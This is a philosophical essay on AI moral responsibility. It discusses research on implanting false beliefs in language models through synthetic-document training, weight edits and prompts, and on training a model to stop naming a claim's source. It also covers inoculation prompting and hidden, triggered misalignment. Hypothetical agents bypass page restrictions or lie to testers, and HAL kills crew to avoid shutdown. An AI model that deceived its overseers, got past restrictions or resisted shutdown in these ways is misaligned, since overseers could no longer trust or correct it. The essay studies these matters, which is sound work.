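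Dennett applies the same reasoning to hardened criminals in whom a surgeon implants the belief that honesty is the best policy. If they can still think about honesty and change their minds, they are, or can become, responsible citizens. He suggests that in that case the surgeon has really implanted a suggestion and removed the prejudice that kept them from accepting it. If they have become rigidly obsessed with honesty, we might feel safe releasing them, but they are not responsible agents. It would be hard to tell which had happened, because the belief is true and little evidence will ever count against it. Dennett says we could find out only by trying to shake their belief.

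He concludes that nobody can simply insert a belief into someone. A belief is "essentially something that has been endorsed" by the person, actively or by default, because it fits with the rest of what they believe. If someone induces a desire or intention in you that is fixed and obsessive, you are not responsible for what it leads you to do, but if relevant considerations can still change it, you are responsible for keeping it, even though someone else induced it.

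An honest person whom nobody could talk into taking a bribe can be admirable rather than obsessed, since they would probably still lie to a murderer who asked where his intended victim was hiding. If one of the altered criminals told the murderer the truth because he believed honesty is the best policy, we would have good evidence that the surgeon had left him with a fixed idea.

It is less clear how open to reasons someone has to be. In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander notes that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called behaviour rational if *some* relevant consideration could influence it, whereas Dennett answers him as if he had meant that *any* relevant consideration could, whatever it was. Almost anything that responds to its surroundings might meet the first standard, but nothing with a finite brain could meet the second. Strander reads Dennett as treating rationality as a matter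 of degree that depends on how many considerations someone takes into account. If rationality does come in degrees, a person or an AI system with an implanted goal could be partly responsible for acting on it.

### Prompts, direct edits and weight updates

Developers and researchers can change what a language model does by prompting it, editing its weights directly, or training it. A model normally responds to what a prompt means, so you can expect an agent to respond in much the same way however you tell it that a file is confidential. A string of meaningless characters that happened to make the agent open the file would be more like the scientist's flashing letters, and it would probably stop working if you changed a few characters.

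In a direct edit, researchers calculate a change to the weights that will make the model connect a subject with a new answer, such as cakes with the wrong oven temperature, without showing the model any evidence about cakes.

The weight updates in ordinary training are harder to classify. The network processes each document or attempt at a task, and the change to its weights depends on how it does so. But the training procedure makes that change even if something in the network counts against the document. That alone doesn't make the update a short-circuit, since reading a newspaper also changes your brain without your choosing which connections change. The newspaper informs you because your resulting beliefs depend on what it says, how well that fits with what you already know, and whether you trust the paper. Researchers can check whether the effects of training on documents depend on the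 same things.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did to language models roughly what someone did to Tom. They chose 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were about recent events, such as a claim that a golfer had turned down a new league. Others were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

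The researchers implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, in three ways. In the first, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best. In the second, they edited the weights directly. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

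The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should set that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's equipment costs. Models trained on the documents mostly did this, as did models with the persuasive prompt, but directly edited models did not. An edit often implanted one consequence of the claim without the others, which is something like Tom having a brother but no name for him.

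Prompted and trained models behaved differently when the researchers challenged the claim. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented documents. This resembles the second story, in which Tom's belief that he has a brother comes with a name and a childhood.

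The least plausible claims were more like the third story. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. Unlike Tom, who asserts both things at once, the model gave one answer or the other depending on the question.

To see how the models represented the claims, Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, like those in the Sokoban study, to tell true statements from false ones. Except for the least plausible claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, after prompting as well as after training. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of the false claims, but missed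 all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Finding a false claim this way doesn't show that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deep if it survives being challenged, but Dennett considers a belief that nothing can shake an obsession. A belief that survives a debate could be either, since a well-informed person also keeps believing that cakes bake at 350°F when a clever opponent argues otherwise. To tell the two apart, researchers could give a model equally good evidence against an implanted falsehood and against an ordinary belief, and see whether it is less likely to give up the falsehood.

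We can also ask whether the models took normal care, as Dennett asks about Tom. The researchers had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for increasing lengths before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. This made almost no difference. The model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice, but it then chose 450°F. If such a model ruined a cake, it would have roughly the excuse that Tom has in the second story. However, Tom could phone his mother, while a model answering from memory can only compare one trained belief with another.

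### Whether training took the documents as evidence

In some respects the models learned from the documents as a reasonable reader would. They adopted a claim more easily the more plausible it was to begin with. The original model's estimate of how likely the false answer was accounted for around 60% of the variation in most of the later measures of belief. The documents also had to be varied, because models trained on many paraphrases of one description could repeat the claim when asked but were worse at working out what followed from it.

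In other respects the documents seem to have worked more like the flashing letters. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When they asked models directly about such documents, the models noticed the warning and said the documents were not trustworthy. Yet training on the documents implanted the more plausible claims about as well as it did without the notice. The warning weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A person who read 40,000 articles marked as lies might absorb some of them by accident, but would have an obvious reason to doubt them all.

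Repetition also counted for more than it should have, since twenty copies of an article give no more evidence than one. When the researchers used far fewer documents and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same, the training instilled the plausible claims about as well. Psychologists have found that people, too, are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before. But people can correct for this once they realise that every copy came from the same source, whereas the training procedure has no step at which the model could do so.

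Models normally keep better track of a claim's source when the claim is in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in a labelled section of the prompt given to Qwen3-8B, a small model. They counted the model as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. When it went along with a claim, it nearly always said that the claim was in the prompt.

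The researchers then trained the model on documents about many different false claims, with the relevant claim in the labelled section before each document, and tested it on claims it had not seen in training. The model believed these new claims 65% of the time after training on 100 claims, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. It invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as out of date. The researchers also looked inside the model with the method Gurnee and colleagues had used to find "spider". Words such as "false" and "wrong" were active in the original model when it processed a false claim from the prompt, but hardly appeared in the trained one.

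This training made the prompt less like information in Dennett's sense. A model that treats a claim as coming from the prompt can discount the claim if the prompt looks unreliable. The trained model had lost only part of that ability, since it gave up the claims under pressure more readily than a model trained on documents about a single claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the claim and never naming the prompt as its source. The model then named the prompt less often. But they point out that this trained the model on almost the same thing they were measuring, so its answers became weaker evidence of what it believed. The same problem affects anyone who rewards a system for sounding as if its goals are its own.

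### The same examples with a different instruction

What a model learns from an example also depends on the instructions that come with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and removed the sentence before testing. The model now answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

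The researchers did the same with more serious misconduct. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure computer code can start to behave badly in general, for example by expressing hostility to humans. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code, the model still learned to write the code, but it showed much less general bad behaviour afterwards. A sentence of similar form that did not mention bad code had no such effect.

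A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the meaning of the instruction matters. The researchers first taught a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Sentences that relied on these associations could then prevent the model from picking up the corresponding habit. The same sentences had not done this before the model learned the associations, so their wording alone cannot explain the effect.

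Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Training on an example makes the model more likely to give that example's answer. In a model with one adjustable weight, the weight changes in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that answer before the update. If the model would answer in Spanish only 2% of the time, the change from a Spanish example is proportional to 0.98. If the instruction has already raised that probability to 90%, the change is proportional to 0.1, nearly ten times smaller. The policy-gradient rule contains the same term, so instructions could have a similar effect on what a model learns from reward, although these experiments trained models to imitate examples and used no reward.

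Similarly, a boy who plays a bully in the school play doesn't usually become one, because he knows why he is saying the lines. The experiments do not show that the model has a similar understanding. It has to process the meaning of "malicious" for the sentence to have its effect, but beyond that, a smaller change to the weights would explain the result. Nothing suggests that the model considered becoming malicious and found reasons against it.

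The bad behaviour may also still be there. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts, including "You write insecure code", could still bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common remedies can leave such behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. If so, the model has learned when to behave badly, which is quite different from deciding not to.

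By Dennett's test, training falls somewhere between teaching and surgery. The meaning and plausibility of the examples affect what the model learns, but a clear warning that they are false can make almost no difference. Dennett would judge a particular system mostly by whether it could still revise what it had learned.

### The case that origins matter in themselves

Other philosophers think that how someone acquired their values can excuse them even if they reason perfectly well now. One of them, Alfred Mele, gives the example of two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has chosen a more varied life. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values and erase whatever would compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys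 it, and when she reflects on her life, she approves of it as fully as Ann does of hers. Mele says that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and Beth is not, although there is no relevant difference between their minds.

Dennett's test has trouble with Beth. If she could still respond to good reasons, she would seem responsible for keeping her new values. But the brainwashers have also removed the values that might have given her a reason to object. She is a little like Tom in the second story, except that Tom could in principle discover that he has no brother, and it isn't obvious what fact Beth would have to discover.

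Mele later devised a case in which there is no earlier self to override. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, one in which the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. She wants a certain event to take place in thirty years' time. She works out exactly which fertilised egg will bring it about, and assembles that egg, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into a man called Ernie, who is sane, thoughtful and open to reasons. Thirty years later he thinks carefully about what to do, acts on his decision and causes the event. The argument runs like this:

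1. Ernie is not responsible for what he did, because of the way Diana made him.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's matters to responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Mele offers the argument as a challenge to compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. He does not claim that the argument succeeds.

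The philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, and his reasoning meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for responsibility. In the first case, neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic universe. Pereboom expects us to say that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either.

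An AI system seems to fit between the second case and the third. But if Pereboom is right, an ordinary human murderer is no more responsible than Plum, and the argument gives no reason to treat AI systems differently from people. Anyone who wants to excuse AI systems because of how they were made, but still blame human beings, has to find a relevant difference between the two, and Pereboom says there is none.

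### Whether a designed agent can be responsible

Some compatibilists answer that Ernie is responsible. John Martin Fischer asks us to suppose that Mary and her partner had produced the same fertilized egg in the usual way. Ernie would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision. It would be odd if he were responsible in that case but not in the original one, only because of what someone wanted thirty years earlier. Compatibilists could likewise reply that if an AI system really understood what it was doing and could respond to reasons, its having been built by a company for profit would not show that it was not responsible.

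Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, explains why many people find such replies unsatisfying. When we hold someone responsible for an act, we want the responsibility to rest ultimately with them, and it doesn't seem to if we can trace the act to earlier events they did not control. Puttergill argues that Dennett makes beliefs and desires compatible with mechanism only by reducing them to something too insubstantial to support blame. This objection applies equally to people and machines, but it may be more persuasive about machines because we know who built them and can often read the records.

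Dennett returned to the subject in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). In a passage quoted on the website Information Philosopher, he discusses what he calls the default responsibility principle, under which you are responsible for the state you are in unless somebody else is. The principle excuses people whose brainwashers manipulated them for some purpose, but does not let anyone shift the blame to society in general. This is hard to reconcile with the 1973 essay, in which the manipulator made no difference and tainted meat was just as good an excuse. Dennett also acknowledges the difficulty of telling good education from bad brainwashing, since teachers too influence us deliberately, partly for their own ends.

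He credited the principle to Mele, who replied in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) that it came from someone else and that he did not accept it. Mele thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible for the state someone is in.

Mele seems to be right about this. If a brain tumour makes a gentle man violent, nobody else is responsible for his condition, but it doesn't follow that he is. The principle would also have strange results for AI systems. Suppose training gives an agent a tendency to bypass barriers, and its developers neither wanted this nor could have foreseen it. The agent would then be responsible for the tendency, because nobody else would be. If the developers had put the tendency there on purpose, the agent would have an excuse. The principle would close every responsibility gap by assigning any leftover blame to the machine, whether or not the machine understood anything.

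### The argument that robots cannot be responsible

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's ideas to argue that robots are not responsible, because of how they came about. Arguments against robot responsibility usually name something that robots lack, such as feelings, which roboticists can promise to add later. Hakli and Mäkelä instead suppose that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, and argue that it still might not be responsible.

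Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's account of what makes a value your own. A value is not authentic if it is compelled, which means roughly that you cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. Mele says that this can be true even of someone who never had any other values, such as a person created by a devil with certain values already fixed. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position. A robot may learn a great deal, but it needs an objective, such as a reward function to maximise, before it will learn anything. They treat the reward function as something like a desire. Because engineers put it there and the robot cannot get rid of it, Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot is not fully responsible for actions that come from it.

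In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same conclusion and extend it to teams of people and machines. Some philosophers have proposed that such a team could be responsible as a whole, with the machine partly responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either.

Their argument is weaker for systems like today's AI agents than it first appears. The reward function is part of the training procedure, and the trained policy doesn't have to represent it, so an agent may not be stuck with a desire for reward. It has whatever goals training produced, and we would need to test whether it can revise them. The experiments on implanted facts suggest that some beliefs produced by training are very hard to change by argument, but goals may be different.

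People also have desires that they did not choose and cannot get rid of. Evolution gave us an aversion to pain before we could reflect on it. Mele's kind of compulsion can occur without anyone doing the compelling, so this aversion seems to be compelled too. Yet we blame people who hurt others to spare themselves a small discomfort. Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that genes and upbringing shape people too, and answer that the kind of influence matters, not whether there was one. They say engineering is closer to brainwashing than to the way people normally acquire their values. To support this, they need to show what is different about the normal way.

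### Making a mechanism your own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that you are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is your own. The process, which they call a mechanism, can be as ordinary as thinking over what to do. You make it your own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that your choices have effects in the world and accepting that other people may fairly resent or praise you for what you do. This view of yourself also has to be based on evidence, which rules out someone who holds it only because a surgeon implanted it.

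Most people reach this view gradually as children. A girl breaks a vase, sees that her mother is upset with her and not with the cat, and comes to think of herself as someone who can do things to people. Beth took responsibility long ago for her old way of making decisions, but not for the one the brainwashers gave her. One worry is that the account lets people off too easily, since someone who sincerely refused to see themselves as open to blame would escape it.

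An AI agent trained on many human apologies can easily write that it accepts responsibility for its mistakes. The condition that its view of itself depend on evidence is harder to meet. If developers had rewarded the agent for accepting responsibility, it might do so even if nothing in it represented its actions as affecting people. Sutradhar and Roger's model learned to stop mentioning where its claims came from once it was rewarded for leaving that out. To test whether an agent's view of itself depended on evidence, researchers could falsely tell it that it had caused some harm, then show it records proving it hadn't, and see whether it withdrew its apology.

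### The comparison with upbringing

Parents also shape children for purposes the children did not choose. They want their children to be honest and kind, and perhaps to take over the family farm. They begin before the children can understand the reasons, and some of their methods, such as praise and stickers, resemble Skinner's use of reinforcement. If being shaped for someone else's ends were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for what they do.

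Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary and kills people. After a few years he begins to feel uneasy, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he had believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä find this story believable about a human being but doubt that one could even imagine it happening to a robot.

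This is easier to imagine now that a language model can write an essay against almost any view it has just defended. But the son's change lasted because what he thought one day changed what he was like the next. A model whose weights no longer change might accept an argument in one conversation and start the next exactly as before. An agent that keeps notes could carry its conclusions forward, but only if it kept consulting the notes and acting on them.

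Children also help shape themselves, a little at first and then more as they grow. A four-year-old asks why she has to share. At ten she points out that her parents don't follow their own rule, and sometimes they change the rule. At fifteen she chooses friends and books that her parents would not have chosen, partly because of the sort of person she wants to be. No single moment makes her values her own, and she never examines all of them.

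In reinforcement learning, a model produces the attempts that the procedure rewards, so in one sense it contributes to its own training, but so did Skinner's pigeon. The girl's contribution is different because her reasons can change what her parents try to teach her. Developers could give a model a larger part by having it judge its own answers against a set of principles and training it on those judgments. They would still write the principles, as parents mostly do for a small child. The model's part would be more like the girl's if it could object to a principle and its developers sometimes rewrote the principle as a result.

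Parents also lose control as a child grows up. If their daughter holds views they dislike at twenty, they can do little except give her reasons to change her mind. A company that dislikes what its model has come to value can give it reasons too, but it can also change the model's weights.

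## What responsibility requires beyond beliefs and goals

An AI system may not be blameworthy for acting on its beliefs and goals, even if they are as much its own as a person's are. A tiger that stalks a villager wants food and believes the villager is food. If he bars himself in a hut, it looks for another way in or gives up. We can predict the tiger well from its beliefs and desires, and something in its brain probably corresponds to them. People may shoot it to protect the village, but they do not usually think it did wrong. Similarly, people do not usually resent a chess program for taking a queen, although it also pursues its goal sensibly.

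### Beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett asks what a being needs, besides being an intentional system, before we can hold it accountable. He counts many things as intentional systems, including dogs, fish, chess computers and even, within very narrow limits, a potted ivy that "wants" the light. He defines a second-order intentional system as one that has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or someone else's. If you hope your sister thinks you are busy, you have a second-order hope.

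It is hard to show that an animal wants someone to believe something. A correspondent told Dennett about his dog, who was allowed to sleep in only one chair. One evening he was sitting in it, and her whimpering did not make him move. She went to the front door and scratched at it, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may have learned that scratching brings him to the door, and done it without wanting him to believe anything. Dennett says that a new trick, such as running to the window and growling, would be better evidence, because she could not already have learned how he would respond to it.

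An AI agent that falsely tells a tester it did not open a file may want the tester to believe this, or it may have learned that such statements tend to be rewarded. The second explanation would be less plausible if the agent had never told that lie before and had fitted it to what this particular tester knew.

The ability to deceive is not enough to make an agent responsible. Some birds feign a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest. Although the trick is instinctive, Dennett says that if we are willing to use the intentional stance, the bird is as much a second-order intentional system as any human being. Yet nobody would hold the bird responsible for misleading the predator.

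Dennett finds a more relevant ability in the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. To be responsible for an intentional action, you must have been aware of it under the relevant description. Oedipus, for example, was not aware that he was marrying his mother. If you were aware of what you were doing, you can say what it was and why you did it. Other people can then argue with your reasons and perhaps change your mind. Dennett thinks that someone who cannot "listen to reason" about some matter cannot be responsible for what they do about it. He allows that we can also be responsible for things we should have noticed, if they were foreseeable results of something we knew we were doing.

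People can argue with themselves as well. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that we often care which of our desires we act on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on a "wanton", and thought that animals and small children are wantons. Dennett adds that to act on a wish about your desires, you have to treat yourself as you would treat another person, by asking yourself what you really want and then offering yourself arguments, threats or bribes. He excludes desires that can be changed only by something like taking a pill, since a pill does not work by giving you a reason.

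An AI agent might write in its notes that it tends to take shortcuts past barriers and ought to ask first. If it later asks because the note gives it a reason to, it is doing roughly what Dennett describes. If it edited its own weights to remove the tendency, that would be more like taking the pill. The philosopher David Wilson correctly observes that Dennett uses the same practical test for these higher-order states as for ordinary beliefs. On Dennett's view, then, the agent has them if we need to attribute them to predict what it will do.

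Dennett denies that even all of this is sufficient. He thinks that being a person is an ideal people only approximate, and that any threshold for it would be arbitrary. He also notes that to show someone is culpable, we show that they knew the act was wrong and freely did it anyway, and this evidence can itself make us doubt that they are a rational person. That doubt seems reasonable when someone burns down their own house for no reason. It seems less reasonable when a thief steals for money, since wanting money is not irrational. Likewise, an AI system that lies when it has nothing to gain may seem more broken than dishonest.

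### Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett applied the condition to machines in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, which first appeared in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*. HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two astronauts suspect it is malfunctioning and discuss disconnecting it. HAL then kills one of them and three hibernating crew members.

In English and American law, murder requires mens rea, a guilty mind. Dennett points out that this depends on what someone believed and intended, or on negligence, and not on remorse or any other feeling. Courts are not more lenient with murderers for being cold-blooded. He thinks existing programs already have simple versions of purposes and beliefs. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. Its designers did not find the winning moves, and would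 not have dared to play some of them. Dennett therefore credits that win to Deep Blue rather than its designers, just as he credits Kasparov rather than his teachers with winning the match.

So Deep Blue deserves the credit for its win, but Dennett gives two reasons why it is not morally responsible for anything. The first is that it has no opportunity to do wrong. It can't cheat, and nothing else it could do on a chessboard would be a misdeed. A human grandmaster might have a duty to lose a game on purpose to save someone's life, but Deep Blue could not know about the life or the duty.

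The second reason is that Deep Blue cannot examine its own thinking. It keeps track of its search to avoid exploring the same line of play twice, but its designers fixed that policy and the program can't reconsider it. It can't discuss the themes in its own play, or notice that it overvalues a kind of position and correct the fault. Dennett says that higher-order beliefs and desires are necessary for moral responsibility, and that Deep Blue shows little sign of them.

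HAL shows signs of reflecting on its own mental states. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, so it notices that the fault is new as well as reacting to it. It complains that it can't put its suspicions about the mission out of its mind. We can't tell whether it is sincere when it assures an astronaut of its enthusiasm for the mission, but Dennett thinks that only a being capable of sincerity could be insincere.

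This evidence was stronger in 1997 than it would be now. No program of that time could have held HAL's side of the conversation, whereas a language model trained on film scripts can produce all of these lines. Before concluding that a model really had a suspicion it could not dismiss, we would want to see the suspicion interfere with its other work and the model do something about it.

Dennett then asks whether HAL has an excuse. It might have had something like an emotional breakdown, which would diminish its responsibility as it would a person's. Its training might have amounted to brainwashing, which Dennett would judge by whether new evidence and argument could still change its mind. Or it might have acted under duress. Dennett says he would argue in court that disconnecting HAL would not have been murder, because its memory would have remained intact, but that HAL may not have known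 this and may have thought it was defending its life. These defences would make no sense for Deep Blue, since lawyers plead duress only for someone who could otherwise be guilty.

HAL also needs to know enough about human life to understand what it is doing to people. Dennett supposes that a machine would learn this most easily by living among people for years in a humanoid body, though he says the body is a practical requirement, not one of principle. He doesn't set the standard very high, since we still blame men who can't see things from a woman's point of view.

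### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them).

An agent's receptivity to reasons has to follow an understandable pattern. A nurse who sees that it would be wrong to give a journalist one patient's records, but sees nothing wrong with handing over a hundred patients' records, has not understood why the records are private. Some of the reasons an agent recognises must also be moral ones. A clever animal can learn that stealing food leads to a beating, and a psychopath may understand that fraud leads to prison. If they cannot see that harm to someone else is itself a reason to stop, they do not meet this condition.

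The standard for reactivity is much lower. The process only has to be one that would lead the person to act differently in at least one situation where they had good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza set the standard low because people often do things they know they should not do, and we blame them for it. They argue that a process that can react to one good reason can react to others, but this is doubtful. A woman with a severe fear of flying might board a plane if it were her only way out of a war, but it would be harsh to blame her for missing a wedding overseas.

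Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person can be responsible for an act even if they could not have acted differently. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him steal if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to steal for his own reasons, and the device does nothing. He could not have avoided stealing, but he seems responsible because his ordinary reasoning led to the theft.

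*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) adapts the account to AI. A system with the right kind of control would recognise what is morally relevant in a situation, react appropriately to moral reasons, respond differently when the reasons differ, and keep its values consistent across contexts. A tester could look for this by giving an agent one task, such as finding a figure on a restricted page, and changing the reasons for and against opening the page.

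| What the tester changes | An agent that responds to the reasons | An agent that has learned to avoid certain words or penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that nobody will check its logs | Still stays out | May go in |
| The notice explains in unfamiliar words that patients expect privacy | Stays out | May go in |
| The owner of the page gives permission | Goes in | May stay out |
| The page is a public article about confidential records | Opens it | May refuse |
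| A patient will die without the figure, and nobody can be reached to give permission | Takes this into account, and reports what it did if it goes in | Behaves as it did before |

No single row would show that the agent recognises why the restriction is there, since an agent can stay out of a page for many reasons. The whole pattern would be harder to produce without that recognition, especially if the tester made up the cases after training ended.

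We also need to apply Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity carefully to a system that acts partly by chance. If an agent goes into the page on most attempts but stays out in 20 of 1,000, we can't conclude that a reason kept it out on those 20. The tester should compare the rates with and without the reason. If telling the agent about the patients' privacy raises the number to 21, that is no evidence that it reacts to the reason. If the number rises to 600, something in the agent is clearly sensitive to what it was told, even though it still goes in on the other 400 attempts, just as people who know better sometimes fail.

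Spizzirri thinks that a system trained on human preferences may only simulate this kind of control. It would respond to whatever raises its score from the reward model, the network that predicts which answers people will like, and not to moral reasons. It would behave like a system with real control in training, but differently in new situations. This may be true of some systems, but it does not follow from how they were trained, since a trained system need not represent its reward. A system that recognises cruelty might score well because raters dislike cruelty, and it would then be responding to the cruelty rather than to the score.

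Spizzirri also says that real control needs a continuing connection to moral life, which a system trained once on a fixed reward does not have. This requirement seems too strict. A man with a brain injury who can no longer form lasting memories learns nothing new about morality, but if he sees today that he is hurting someone and carries on, he still seems at least partly to blame.

### List's three conditions for free will

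Philosophers have often called the control that responsibility requires "free will". In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that an AI system could have it. He thinks any being has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different things it could do. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

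List argues that a computer can meet the second condition even though each of its steps follows from the one before, because what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose an agent could be in any of 10,000 exact internal states, in all of which it wants a figure from a page it knows is restricted. In 9,000 of them it next asks permission, and in the other 1,000 it bypasses the restriction. Each exact state allows only one next step, but the description "wants the figure and knows that the page is restricted" allows both. List thinks this is the right level of description for questions about choice. Economists also describe shoppers at this level, without describing their neurons.

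A coin also has alternatives in this sense, since "tossed in the air" allows both heads and tails, but it does not have free will because it has no goals. One could still object that an agent in one of the 1,000 states was always going to bypass the restriction, so it makes little difference that we could describe the agent less exactly. List can answer that if determinism is true, the same holds for every human choice.

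List proposes a two-part test for causal control. Your intention to vote yes controls the raising of your arm if you would not have raised it without the intention, and would have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. Bush and colleagues tested something close to this in Sokoban, where changing the route that the network represented changed its moves. List does not try to settle whether any current system has free will.

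List thinks we should say that something has free will only if treating it as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives. He denies that a simple chess computer has free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. This argument is not very convincing. There are far too many chess positions to write out the rule case by case, so in practice we would have to say that the computer makes whichever move its objective function rates highest. List concedes in a footnote that one might then say this description still relies on the idea of choosing.

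List thinks responsibility requires more than free will. As he defines it, free will helps to explain what something does, and great apes plausibly have it. Responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to think about right and wrong, which he says non-human animals largely lack. So a tiger that attacks a villager may have chosen freely but not be to blame. List also says a being could meet all three of his conditions for free will without being conscious.

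### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks that language models fail at an earlier stage. The argument that Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to see one's actions as one's own.
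3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to see their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not responsible for anything.

Intentionality here is the property of being about something. If you see a dog in a yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and you are mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he thinks that any intentionality in a language model is derived.

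Keshet's title refers to how a model picks its next word. The network gives each possible word a probability, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet says this variation is not a choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of what they do.

He is right that the final draw is not a choice, but that tells us nothing about the processing before it. The program can also be set to take the most probable word every time, which removes the randomness and leaves the network unchanged. If the model ever acts for reasons, they must be in the processing that makes one word more probable than another.

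To support premise 4, Keshet says that models are trained to predict the next word of existing text, without sampling any text of their own. This is true of pretraining but false of training by reward, where the policy-gradient rule requires attempts sampled from the model itself. Spizzirri accurately describes training on human preferences as optimising the model's own outputs.

The correction removes part of Keshet's support for premise 4. He uses the claim about training to argue that a model's competence comes from picking up patterns in language rather than from grasping meaning. But a model trained by reward has also produced actions and changed because of their results. Those results, such as whether a file opens when an AI agent requests it, don't depend on what people have written about files. On Butlin's account, this kind of training history makes something an agent, and on Dretske's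 it can give an inner state the function of representing something.

But a weaker form of the argument survives. Skinner's pigeon also produced its own movements and changed because of their results, and nobody thinks that it made commitments. Keshet can also fall back on older arguments that do not mention training. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by their shape, and that this can never amount to understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. He compared the problem to learning a first language from a dictionary alone. An agent that acts on websites and sees the results has at least a little more to go on than definitions. These arguments may be right, but they are controversial, and Keshet mostly cites them without answering their critics.

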